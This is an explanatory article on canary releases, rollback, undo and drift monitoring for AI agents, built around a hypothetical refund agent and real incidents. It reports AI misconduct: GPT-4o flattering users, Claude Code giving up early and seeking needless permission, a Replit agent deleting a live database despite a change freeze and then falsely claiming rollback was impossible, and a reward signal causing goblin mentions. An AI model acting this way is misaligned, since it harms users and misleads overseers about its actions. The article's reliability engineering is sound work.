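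Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD, found signs of a decline in Claude Code by analysing records of 6,852 of her own sessions, containing 234,760 tool calls. The agent had previously studied code before changing it, but had shifted to editing it first. According to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*, she also found that instances of the agent giving up early, avoiding responsibility or asking for unnecessary permission rose from zero in early March to about ten a day.

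Laurenzo attributed the decline to a February update that hid the model's reasoning. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that the update changed only the display, and Anthropic's later account does not list it among the causes. Her measure probably detected a real change in behaviour but did not identify its cause.

### Why the checks missed the faults

OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o with the wrong measure, and Anthropic evaluated the length limit in Claude Code with one that was too narrow. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's report, Willison (2025) argued that OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let evaluations and A/B tests overrule its expert testers. A human tester can notice a fault that nobody has thought to measure. But an operator that blocks every release a tester finds slightly odd will also block many good ones, so testers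 need to describe the behaviour well enough for others to check it.

A canary group can also use the product differently from other users. Anthropic's employees were in effect an early canary for Claude Code, but many ran different software from other users. Even a random sample of users can miss a fault if the test ends before they reach the conditions that trigger it. A two-minute test conversation with the refund agent won't show what happens when a customer returns the next day, so the shop should include such delays in its tests.

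Some harm takes longer to appear than any practical canary lasts. A user may rate a flattering reply highly and, a month later, make a bad decision that it encouraged. Anthropic's routing fault had been running for more than three weeks when another change made it much worse, so a three-day canary in early August would have ended long before the peak.

Combining several changes can hide both a fault and its cause. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately and then evaluates the combined model, but it did not test the combination for sycophancy. Anthropic introduced two faults within about a day in August 2025, when a third was already present.

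Engineers can look for the cause of a problem by removing each change in turn and repeating the tests, as Anthropic did with its prompt. For five changes, this takes six test runs, including one with all five in place, compared with 32 for every possible combination. The method finds a harmful pair if removing either change fixes the problem, but it can miss the cause if two changes each do the same harm independently, because the problem remains when only one is removed.

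### What the developers changed, and whether it works

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality as a reason to block a launch, even if the A/B results looked good. It added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to give hands-on testing more weight, improve its A/B measures, run an early test with volunteers, and describe each update's known limitations.

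OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main GPT-5 model did nearly three times as well as the latest GPT-4o on an offline sycophancy test. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. OpenAI now measures the behaviour that its 2025 test missed, but it still uses user preferences as one of the signals to train the router that chooses which GPT-5 model answers a question.

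Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* describes two outside studies that also found improvements. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs. These improvements don't show that the new release process would stop an unfamiliar fault, because OpenAI also changed the models and their training.

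A harmless fault suggests that this weakness remained. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that several models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and similar creatures because a reward signal intended for an optional "Nerdy" personality favoured replies containing creature words. The word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT after the launch of GPT-5.1, but OpenAI found the cause only after launching GPT-5.4, when GPT-5.5 was already in training.

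The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per reply as the rest of ChatGPT. Counting the mentions by personality revealed the source, but only after users and employees had noticed the pattern. As with flattery, the training reward changed behaviour that the launch evaluations did not measure.

OpenAI sometimes releases a model despite a measured decline. On 29 October 2026, it updated GPT-6 Luna, the model in ChatGPT's free version, to give shorter and less flattering replies. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than its predecessor on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Luna's score on OpenAI's mental-health test fell from 51.73 to 48.68. The new score has a standard error of about 0.97. If the old score was equally uncertain, the fall is about 2.2 times the standard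 error of the difference, so it is probably real.

OpenAI published these results with the update, as it had promised in 2025. This lets users judge the trade-off but does not protect those who never read the technical notes. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had also dropped a model launch planned for October.

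Anthropic responded to its 2025 faults by adding tests for unexpected characters and developing evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. The 2026 faults only partly tested these measures because they were in Claude Code, outside the systems that had failed before. Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that the API and the systems running the models were unaffected. The improved evaluations may have helped, but Anthropic does not say they did.

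After the 2026 faults, Anthropic promised to have more staff use the public version of Claude Code and to run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to the tool's system prompt. It also promised to gradually roll out changes that might reduce the model's intelligence, with a soak period in which each change runs for some time before it spreads further.

Anthropic also tested its AI code reviewer on the changes behind the faults. Opus 4.7 found the caching error when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since it concerns one known error and gives no false-alarm rate. Better automated review matters because Claude now writes about 90% of Claude Code's code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). InfoQ also reports that the team says it still lacks one of the controls it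 needs.

### What published failures leave out

Published postmortems describe bad changes that escaped, that somebody noticed, and that the company chose to explain. Anthropic says it does not usually share so much technical detail. Companies rarely publish reports on bad releases that a canary stopped. The three cases therefore show how canaries can fail but not how often, because estimating the failure rate would require the number of bad changes stopped as well as the number that got through.

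Waze estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents. This is one of the few public figures for the benefit of canaries, though Waze doesn't explain it. Davidovich and Chamley add that this quarter includes most of the incidents that affect users, so the benefit may be greater than the figure implies. Taken literally, the estimate means that three out of four incidents would still happen.

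The estimate is Waze's own and concerns conventional software. It comes from an article that promotes the canary tool and was co-written by a Waze engineer. The article recommends measuring response time, errors and spare capacity, but none of these measurements would have revealed that GPT-4o was flattering its users.

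## Rolling back automatically, and what a rollback cannot undo

After each canary stage, the operator can promote the new version to more traffic, hold it at its current share, roll it back, or ask a person to decide. The operator should write the rules for this choice before the canary starts, because people who want a release to succeed may excuse a bad result, as some Google engineers did when they ignored failed canaries.

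Holding makes sense when the data are inconclusive. Lonkar distinguishes between rejected and inconclusive versions in his procedure for agent updates. The old version stays in place in both cases, but the log should record which result occurred, because a rejected version needs repair while an inconclusive one may only need more data. The operator may collect more data only if the original plan allowed for it or the test permits repeated looks at the data. Lonkar also wants every canary to have a stated stop condition and a named authority who can stop it.

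The robot-upgrade study by Qin and colleagues adds the option of restricting the new version. The shop could let the new version of the refund agent keep answering questions but withdraw its permission to pay.

### A ladder for the refund agent

The ladder below assumes that an automatic check detects wrong refunds soon after the agent pays them. The "odds" come from the sequential test for counts described earlier, adjusted for each stage's share of traffic.

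| Share of traffic | Minimum wait | Automatic rollback | Loss if every refund is wrong for 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 hour and 40 conversations | Three software errors in the first 40 conversations | $83 |
| 5% | 1 day | Odds of 20 that the new version pays more wrong refunds | $420 |
| 25% | 2 days | The same | $2,100 |
| 100% | Old version stays ready for 14 days | Absolute limits only, as no control group remains | $8,300 |

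At any stage, a single disclosure of another customer's data also triggers a rollback.

The 1% stage is meant to catch only obvious faults. A healthy version with errors in 1% of conversations has less than a 1% chance of reaching three errors in 40 conversations, while a version that fails in 20% of conversations has a 99% chance. At the 5% stage, a tenfold rise in wrong refunds should trigger a rollback in about two hours, and a threefold rise within a day. If the rate only doubles, the 25% stage should detect it after about 18 hours, and waiting two days allows for detection that takes longer by chance. The old version stays ready for 14 days because some refund cases stay open for ten days until a returned parcel arrives.

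Missing data should never count as a pass. If a measure disappears for the canary alone, the shop should hold for 15 minutes and then roll back, since the new version is probably the cause. If the measure disappears for both groups, the monitoring has probably failed, and a person should investigate because a rollback won't fix it. The same applies when both groups get worse at the same time, for example because the model's supplier is slow. If the canary has handled too few conversations, as on a quiet night, the shop should wait longer.

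### The two costs of a trigger

A sensitive trigger stops good releases, and an insensitive one lets bad releases pass. AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, suggests setting thresholds to match the agent's current performance and tightening them as its record improves. The shop can also estimate both costs:

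yearly cost = good releases × share stopped × cost of each stop + bad releases × share passed × cost of each pass

Suppose the shop makes 100 releases a year, and ten of them double the rate of wrong refunds. Stopping a good release costs $2,000 in delay and staff time. A bad release that passes costs $4,000 a day for the ten days it takes somebody to notice. The table uses the canary size that gave an 80% chance of detection with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and varies only the trigger.

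| Good releases stopped | Bad releases passed | Cost of stops | Cost of passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41% | $1,800 | $164,000 | $166,000 |
| 5% | 20% | $9,000 | $80,000 | $89,000 |
| 20% | 6% | $36,000 | $26,000 | $62,000 |
| 50% | 2% | $90,000 | $7,000 | $97,000 |

The customary 5% setting is not the cheapest here, but if only one release in 100 were bad, it would cost about $17,900 a year, compared with $42,200 for the 20% setting. The calculation also leaves out the effect of frequent false alarms on staff, who may start to override the trigger.

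Whether a person should confirm a rollback depends partly on the cost of waiting. If every refund is wrong, waiting ten minutes costs about $140 at 5% of traffic and $2,800 at full traffic. The shop can ask someone during a small canary, but after full release it should return traffic to the old version first and discuss the cause later. Whatever the share of traffic, a person should decide if the release changed the format of stored data or if the old version may no longer work. Lonkar recommends that operators classify a change by risk before they evaluate it, and use that class to decide who approves the change and who may reverse it.

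### How quickly the old version should return

AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* sets a target of under five minutes for restoring an agent's earlier behaviour, whether a person or an automatic alarm starts the rollback. This is guidance, and AWS gives no data on how many operators meet the target or how much harm it prevents. A large service may need far longer. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about 24 hours.

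AWS advises operators to roll back to a baseline version they have explicitly marked as known-good, rather than the previous one, which may have been live for only an hour. It also recommends rehearsing rollbacks every quarter. arc42 suggests a stricter test: engineers release a deliberately faulty build, such as one with 5% errors, and check that the canary analysis rolls it back before its share of traffic grows. A second drill checks that traffic returns within a set time, such as 60 seconds. These drills test traffic routing, so a service can pass them while its data remain wrong.

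### What remains after traffic returns

*Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's state into its own context, which an operator can always cut back to an earlier point, and its changes to the outside world, which an operator can reverse only in part. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. That count includes restoring a memory, undoing a half-finished task and reversing an outside effect such as a payment, which was the rarest of the three.

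The refund shop could face all of the following problems after it returns traffic to the old version.

| What has changed | What goes wrong | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Data format | The old version misreads orders that the new one saved | Write both formats until nobody needs the old version |
| Memory | The old version reads a bad note and repeats the fault | Label each note with the version that wrote it |
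| Queued jobs | The payment program pays refunds that the new version approved | Hold the queue during a rollback and recheck its contents |
| Supplier's model | The old version cannot start because the supplier has withdrawn its model | Test a replacement before the withdrawal date |
| Messages | Customers rely on refunds that the new version promised | Keep a list of recipients and decide which promises to honour |
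| Money | Customers have already received wrong refunds | Reclaim the money or accept the loss |

Data format changes cause trouble because the canary and the old version usually share one database. If the canary saves an amount in cents and the old version uses dollars, the old version will read a $40 refund as $4,000. This can happen while the canary is running as well as after the rollback.

Restoring a copy of the whole database can cause further damage. If the shop restores its noon copy at 3 pm, it loses three hours of genuine orders along with the faulty records. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested this problem in *Can You Undo It?*, using small text files that a second writer changed after the agent. Restoring the saved copy recovered the original text but erased the second writer's work. Merging the changes preserved that work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and the program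 set overlapping edits aside instead of merging them. The shop could similarly correct only the records that the faulty version changed, provided each record includes the hash of the version that changed it.

### Knight Capital's partial rollback

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, made its losses worse by removing new code while the old code remained and new orders kept arriving. Its order router did not use an AI model. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the events, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

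The router, SMARS, split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to the markets. Knight had stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg that a parent order was complete, and did not retest the function.

In July 2012, Knight installed new code over several days to prepare for a New York Stock Exchange trading programme due to start on 1 August. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a marker on an order, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. Installing the code gradually gave little protection because no orders would carry the flag until the programme started.

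On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because its check for when to stop no longer worked. The router turned 212 parent orders into more than four million trades in 45 minutes, covering 397 million shares. Knight ended up with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks. It also had short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others, meaning it had sold shares that it still had to deliver. Knight lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million for each minute of trading.

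Knight's staff looked for the cause while the router continued to trade. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven correctly updated servers. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers began to run Power Peg too. The old code had been harmless only while no orders used that flag. To roll back safely, staff would also have had to stop the flagged orders or disconnect the router from the market.

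From about 8:01 am, an internal system sent 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not act on them before trading opened at 9:30. One account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The SEC concluded that having a second person check the installation could have prevented the event.

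The equivalent check for the refund shop is to compare the manifest's hash on every server after a release and again after a rollback. An automatic rollback should restore the accepted types of incoming job along with everything in the manifest.

### Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

The shop can classify each action as reversible, compensable or irreversible before giving the agent a tool. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: the operator has a full record of the earlier state, the operator can write it back without anyone else's help, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. A log of what happened may meet the first condition but not the other two.

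| Class | Refund agent's actions | What to require first |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Correct an address before dispatch; close a support ticket | A saved copy of the record, confirmed before the change |
| Compensable | Pay a refund; send a replacement | A delay, a spending limit, and approval for large amounts |
| Irreversible | Send personal data; permanently delete an account | A person's approval, or no permission at all |

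An action's class can change over time. If the shop holds each payment for an hour, a refund is reversible during that hour. In the example where a fault makes every refund wrong for 30 minutes, the shop would still hold all 208 payments. Once the money leaves, the shop can only compensate for the error. If 70% of customers return the money and each case costs $10 to handle, the shop still loses about $4,600 of the original $8,300.

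A spending limit helps against a different fault, such as an agent paying the same refund repeatedly. The agent pays about 420 refunds an hour on average, so the shop might set a limit of 1,000 an hour to allow for busy periods. That would stop the repeated payments after $40,000, much as a working limit could have stopped Knight's router. It would not stop an agent that pays the usual number of refunds to the wrong people.

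Approval takes more human time than any other safeguard. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs of agents doing legitimate work and found that their approval rules would have interrupted the agents 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. At that rate, the refund agent would need 157,000 approvals a day. If the shop requires approval only for refunds over $200, and these make up 2% of all refunds, it needs 200 approvals a day, which take one person under seven hours at two minutes each.

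The classification is uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that do more than read data, they put 115 in their most severe class. When one of the two reviewed 148 of these labels, mostly by approving an AI model's suggestions, he agreed with 75 and chose a stricter class for 67. Some of the disagreement was about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders might see the change. An operator who can't answer those questions should use the stricter class.

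### Agents that deleted production data

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a specialist in online software businesses, even though he had ordered a freeze on all changes. Tom's Hardware reported that, by the agent's own account, it had wiped records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. LatestLY quotes Lemkin's later post that "the rollback did work", while Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. Either way, enough survived the deletion for him to restore the records. An operator should therefore keep written recovery instructions and follow them even if the agent advises otherwise.

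Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had begun automatically separating development databases from production ones, improving its rollback system, and building a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. The separation is the strongest safeguard against this fault because it removes the agent's access to live data during development, whereas the freeze had been only an instruction.

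A few days later, according to the software engineer Vanlightly, Google's Gemini CLI coding agent deleted files belonging to a user who was trying it out. The damage was smaller because the files were personal, but the agent again had permission to destroy the only working copy.

The PocketOS deletion of April 2026 was more serious because the agent's single call also removed the backups. A backup offers little protection against an agent that can delete it with the same credential. The operator should store at least one copy under a separate account, keep deleted data for a fixed period, and regularly restore a copy to confirm it works.

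These accounts come largely from the people affected and from press reports, and they don't reveal how often such deletions happen.

### Research on undo for agents

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes the most developed design, in which separate agents detect a failure in a cloud system, diagnose it, repair it and undo the repair if it fails. Only the repair and undo agents can change anything, and they never do so at the same time.

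STRATUS treats each repair as a transaction, a group of steps that the system either keeps or reverses as a whole:

1. Record the current state and measure how severe the failure is.
2. Carry out up to 20 commands.
3. Measure the severity again. Keep the repair if the system is still running and the failure is no worse; otherwise, undo it.

Severity is a weighted sum of the number of alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. In one example, a repair raises severity from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so STRATUS keeps the repair. In another, a faulty program version raises severity from 15 to 30, and the undo agent returns it to 15. The agent works through the recorded actions from last to first and restores each affected part. STRATUS refuses any action that has no undo, or replaces it with one that does. For example, it moves a file to backup storage instead of deleting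 it.

Severity after a completed transaction can therefore never exceed its starting level, as long as every undo is exact and nothing else changes the system meanwhile. The guarantee does not apply during a transaction, so customers experience the rise from 15 to 30 even if the system later reverses it. The severity score can also miss silent faults, since a repair that makes the refund agent pay the wrong people may raise no alerts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult when actions affect an application's own data or outside services.

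STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many problems as earlier agents on two sets of simulated cloud failures, with each of the three models tested. Chen and colleagues credit much of this improvement to undo, which lets the agent try a repair, reverse it and try another. The evidence comes from benchmarks and from models available in early 2025. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, recommends safety rules that allow operators to roll back agents' actions, but cites only STRATUS in support.

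Other designs deal with actions that have no exact reverse. *POLAR* (2026) describes an earlier system, SagaLLM, in which a model prepares a compensating action for each step of a task and runs these actions in reverse order if the task fails. If the shop charges a customer and then cannot book a courier, the system would refund the charge and return the item to stock. This works only if the model has written the right compensating actions. *POLAR* itself estimates how reversible an action is before the agent takes it, and blocks actions that score too low. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) records which steps depend on which others, so that after a failure it can reverse or replan only the affected part of a task.

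Even a standard undo command can fail in unusual conditions. Waghmare and Sufi tested one in Git, a program that tracks versions of files. The command normally reversed an agent's saved change, but it did not restore the full earlier state if the agent was in the middle of merging two sets of changes. Operators should therefore test undo on half-finished work as well as on simple cases.

Qin and colleagues tested rollback of a robot arm's abilities in simulation. They activated a new version of an ability, such as grasping, then added sensor noise, delayed the arm's movements or changed the objects it handled. Rollback succeeded in 79.6% of attempts. They estimated that the rate would fall to 58.3% if the system did not check before activation that the old version could still be restored, and to 52.1% if it did no monitoring afterwards. Both estimates came mainly from recorded runs, not from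 repeating the whole experiment. On a real robot, restoring the old version would not recover or repair an object that the new version had already dropped or broken.

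## Detecting gradual change in live behaviour

Once a release serves everyone, the shop has no control group. If wrong refunds rise from 100 to 150 a day two months later, staff have no customers on the old version to compare against. They have to compare the system with its own past behaviour and then work out what changed.

The inputs may have changed. If the shop starts selling furniture, the agent will receive more questions about damage in transit, which it may handle badly. Researchers call this virtual drift. In real drift, also called concept drift, the inputs look the same but the correct answer is different. A photo of a broken mug used to be good evidence for a refund, but it is weaker evidence once customers can generate them with an AI model. A dependency may also have changed, such as the supplier's model, the order database or a retrieved document.

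The shop can notice new kinds of input without knowing any correct answers, because it only has to compare this month's messages with last month's. It can often notice a changed dependency without them too, because an identical request now gets a different reply. But it can't detect a changed relation between input and answer until somebody finds out the right answers. In tests reported in *What Changed?* (2026), a detector that used only inputs raised no false alarms but missed every change of this kind.

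### Four ways to look for change

The cheapest method is to replay a fixed set of test requests every day. Replaying 500 conversations adds about 0.5% to the shop's model bill. The requests should go through the same servers and read the same documents as customers' requests, with only the payments simulated, or the replay will miss faults there. The replay may also detect a supplier's unannounced model change. It can't detect new kinds of request, and its stored answers go out of date when the refund policy changes.

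The shop can also compare the distribution of inputs, such as order values, languages or topics, with an earlier period. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which sorts the inputs into groups and calculates

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

If damaged parcels rise from 10% to 20% of refund requests and everything else falls from 90% to 80%, the PSI is 0.08. Many companies set the alarm at 0.2, so this doubling would not trigger it.

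Small samples can cause false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five detectors for 30 simulated days on census data that had not changed. With 50 records a day, the population stability index (PSI) raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 150 records it did so on about 12 days, and with 200 on fewer than two. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two distributions, averaged less than one false alarm in 30 days at every sample size and was the best all-round detector in the study. Singh concludes that a stricter threshold, which corrects for testing many features at once, greatly reduced false alarms, but the paper's detailed counts are the same with and without it.

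Grading a random sample of live conversations measures quality directly. People would need 33 hours to grade 1,000 conversations at two minutes each, so the shop will probably use a model to grade most of them.

The shop can also keep a small group of customers on the old version for months. If complaints rise only on the new version, the release is probably the cause, perhaps because its memory has been filling with bad notes, whereas a rise in both groups probably has a cause outside the release. With 1% of traffic on the old version, the shop needs about 16 days to detect a doubling of wrong refunds, the same as with a canary of that size. The drawbacks are that customers in this group miss improvements and the supplier may retire the old model.

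| Method | Different inputs | Changed correct answers | Changed dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily replay | No | No, until someone updates the stored answers | Yes, if the replay uses the live dependency |
| Input comparison | Yes | No | Only if the dependency supplies inputs |
| Graded sample | If they cause more mistakes | Yes, if the grader knows the new answers | If it causes more mistakes |
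| Group on the old version | Only if the versions handle them differently | Only if the versions handle them differently | Only if the old version does not share it |

### Adding up small excesses

A small decline can stay within the normal variation of any single day. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the daily excesses until they become obvious. Suppose the shop grades 1,000 conversations a day and normally finds 20 bad ones. It chooses an allowance of 25 and calculates

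today's total = the larger of 0 and (yesterday's total + today's bad conversations − 25)

On a normal day the sum falls by five on average, but it can't go below zero, so a good month can't offset a bad week that follows it. If the true level rises to 30, the sum grows by about five a day, so an alarm set at 20 should sound after about four days. In the table, the rise happens on day 4.

| Day | Bad conversations | Difference from 25 | Total |
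|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | −7 | 0 |
| 2 | 26 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 22 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | 31 | +6 | 6 |
| 5 | 27 | +2 | 8 |
| 6 | 34 | +9 | 17 |
| 7 | 29 | +4 | 21: alarm |

Across all 100,000 conversations, a rise from 2% to 3% means 1,000 more bad ones a day, or about 4,000 before the alarm. A simpler rule that raises an alarm on any day with at least 34 bad conversations would take about as long to detect the rise, but it would give a false alarm roughly once a year. If days differ only by chance, the cumulative sum goes at least 18 years between false alarms on average.

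*Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026) states that, in general, a higher alarm level makes false alarms exponentially rarer, while the delay grows only in proportion to the level. Here, raising the level from 20 to 30 lengthens the delay from four days to six and makes false alarms about 80 times rarer.

Chance alone gives the daily count a standard deviation of 4.4, and weekends, sales and delivery strikes add more variation. If the actual standard deviation is 8, the same test will raise a false alarm about every four months. The shop should therefore set the allowance and the alarm level from several months of its own records.

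### A baseline that follows the decline

Many monitoring systems compare today with the last few weeks, so that nobody has to update the baseline by hand. This can hide a slow decline because the bad days become part of the baseline.

Suppose the number of bad conversations in the daily sample rises by one every ten days. With the allowance fixed at 25, the alarm should sound by about day 70, when the count has reached 27. If the shop instead sets the allowance to the average of the previous 30 days plus five, that average trails the current level by only about 1.5 bad conversations, so on a typical day the count is below the allowance and the total returns to zero. After 200 days the agent fails 40 conversations out of 1,000, twice as many as at the start, and the shop has probably received no alarm.

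Staff can detect gradual change by keeping a fixed reference, like the one in Lonkar's procedure for agent updates, alongside the moving baseline. The moving baseline still helps them spot sudden changes.

### Tests that run without an end date

A drift monitor may run for years, so its tests must stay valid however often staff check the results, as the sequential tests used for canaries do.

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) presents a test for models that attach probabilities to their predictions. Suppose a model gives a parcel a 70% chance of arriving within three days. If the parcel takes exactly three days, the test records 0.7. It then ranks each new value among all the earlier ones. As long as the relation between the model's predictions and the outcomes stays the same, every rank is equally likely.

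The test works like a gambler who bets on where the next value will rank. It divides the ranks into 100 equal bins and bets more on the bins where earlier ranks fell most often. If 2% of past ranks fell in a bin instead of the expected 1%, a new rank there roughly doubles the money at stake. The gambler's wealth after observation t is

M(t) = e(t) × [M(t − 1) + 1 ÷ (t × (t + 1))]

where e(t) is the payoff for each unit bet. The fraction is a small new stake, which lets the test pick up a change that starts at any time, and all the stakes together never exceed 1. The test raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, so this threshold carries the same 1-in-20 limit on false alarms as the odds in the canary test.

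Farran tried this on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after. The test raised a false alarm in 3.8% of them and detected the change in all the others. The average delay was 77 observations for an abrupt change and 189 for a gradual one, but 1,919 for a change that began in part of the data and spread.

An older method, ADWIN, which compares newer with older data in a window of varying length, did better in this benchmark. Its false-alarm rate was 0.9%, and its delays were 27, 27 and 115 observations. However, it gives no guarantee for a stream of unlimited length. Page–Hinkley, a close relative of the cumulative sum, raised false alarms in 99.6% of streams. Farran ran all the older methods with a software library's default settings, so this result reflects the defaults more than Page–Hinkley itself.

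Farran's test is also vulnerable to a moving baseline, because new values join the ranking. Changed behaviour gradually becomes normal and the signal fades. The test also adapts slowly after a long stable period, when an operator may be least watchful. Farran suggests resetting its betting history periodically. *What Changed?* warns that a guarantee on false alarms then covers only the time between two resets. An operator that wants a 5% limit on false alarms over the system's lifetime has to divide it among those periods, for example 2.5% before the first reset, 1.25% before the next, and so on.

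### Correct answers that arrive late

The shop may not learn that a refund was wrong until the customer returns an empty box or a bank disputes the payment. If the correct answers take three weeks to arrive, the cumulative sum will raise an alarm about 25 days after the rise instead of four, after 25,000 additional bad conversations.

Late answers can also make a new fault look like an improvement. Suppose only 40% of complaints arrive within a week. A batch of conversations that eventually draws 30 complaints will show only 12 after seven days, which looks better than an older batch with 20. The shop should therefore compare batches at the same age, for example by counting only complaints received within seven days of each conversation.

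*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes that long delays make it impractical to monitor performance directly. Operators then often watch the inputs or the model's predictions, assuming that a change there may mean worse performance. This can miss the generated photos of broken mugs, because neither the requests nor the agent's decisions need to look different. Grading a random sample without waiting for the final outcome is slower and more expensive than watching inputs or predictions, but it can catch the photos if the graders investigate the claims.

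### Graders that change or share the agent's mistakes

If a model grades the agent, the measurements also depend on that model. If the supplier updates that model and it becomes stricter, the agent's measured quality falls even though the agent has not changed. The shop might then roll back a healthy version.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates change in the agent from change in the model grader with "anchors", recorded items that people have already graded. The current grader rescores them at regular intervals. The agent cannot alter old recordings, so a lasting change in the anchors' scores must come from the grader.

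Li tested this on 1,498 human-rated replies from an AI assistant, replayed as streams of 1,200 items. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the first 300 items, and then Li replaced it with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores. The stream included one anchor, drawn from a set of 200, for every five items. The table compares three tests on the same anchor scores, with 60 runs for each.

| Test | False alarms with no change | Changes detected |
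|---|---|---|
| Li's continuous test | 3% | 97% |
| Ordinary significance test, repeated after each score | 75% | 73% |
| Page–Hinkley, calibrated on unchanged streams | 8% | 8% |

Li's test needed a median of 498 items to detect the change, which would take about half a day at 1,000 graded conversations a day. When Li instead gave the original grader a stricter prompt, the method correctly attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 runs.

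A stricter grader also sets off the alarm for the agent's own quality. Li's method attributes the change to the grader only if the anchor alarm comes first or soon afterwards, so anchors have to be frequent enough to set it off in time. With 50 anchors and one for every 20 items, the method wrongly attributed a simulated change to the system in 48 of 60 runs. These runs replayed recorded scores, so the method still needs to be tested on a live product.

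Anchors reveal a change in the grader but not a mistake it has always made. If the agent and the grader both count the 30-day limit from delivery when under the policy it runs from purchase, the grader will approve the late refunds that result. A shared mistake is more likely when both use the same model or the same wording of the policy. People should therefore check a random sample of the conversations, including some that the grader passed.

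Suppose the grader marks 2% of conversations as bad, and people recheck 700 over a week and find 21 bad ones that it passed. The corrected rate is 5%, with a standard error of about 0.6 points from the recheck. The check takes 23 hours a week and is precise enough to expose a large, but not a small, shared mistake.

### Small groups inside a good average

Suppose 3% of the shop's customers write in Spanish, and the agent's failure rate for them triples from 2% to 6%. In a random sample of 1,000 conversations, the expected number of failures rises from 20 to 21.2. The cumulative sum with an allowance of 25 will probably never detect the change.

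The remedy is to grade more conversations from the small group and keep a separate total for it. With 300 Spanish conversations a day, the expected number of bad ones rises from 6 to 18. Li found the same effect in simulation, where a test on the pooled scores never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, but separate tests for each topic did. Each test adds a risk of a false alarm, so Li divides the permitted risk among the tests. The shop still has to choose the groups in advance, and it can miss harm to customers who share a trait that nobody recorded.

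### The risk score for US veterans

The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) uses a score called Care Assessment Needs (CAN) to estimate which patients are likely to die or enter hospital within 90 days. It covers more than five million people, and the VA uses it to plan individual care and allocate resources. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied version 2.5, a statistical model trained on 2016 data, to records from 2016 to 2020 and compared its scores with what happened to the patients.

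Among the 10% of veterans with the highest scores, the share who died or entered hospital fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which corresponds to about 18,000 more false positives. Little changed before 2019, and most of the shift came around the COVID-19 pandemic. Two common summary measures, overall accuracy and the AUC, did not reveal the shift because neither changed notably. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above one who does not.

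Most of this decline came from the outcome becoming less common. The share of patients who died or were hospitalised fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, possibly because fewer people went to hospital during the pandemic. The score identified about 48% of these patients at both the start and the end of the study. With that share unchanged, the rarer outcome alone would have reduced the 18.3% to about 14.4%. The score was therefore ranking patients about as well as before, but a flagged patient was less likely to die or be hospitalised. *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* reports a similar effect and recommends publishing the frequency of the outcome beside any measure that depends on it.

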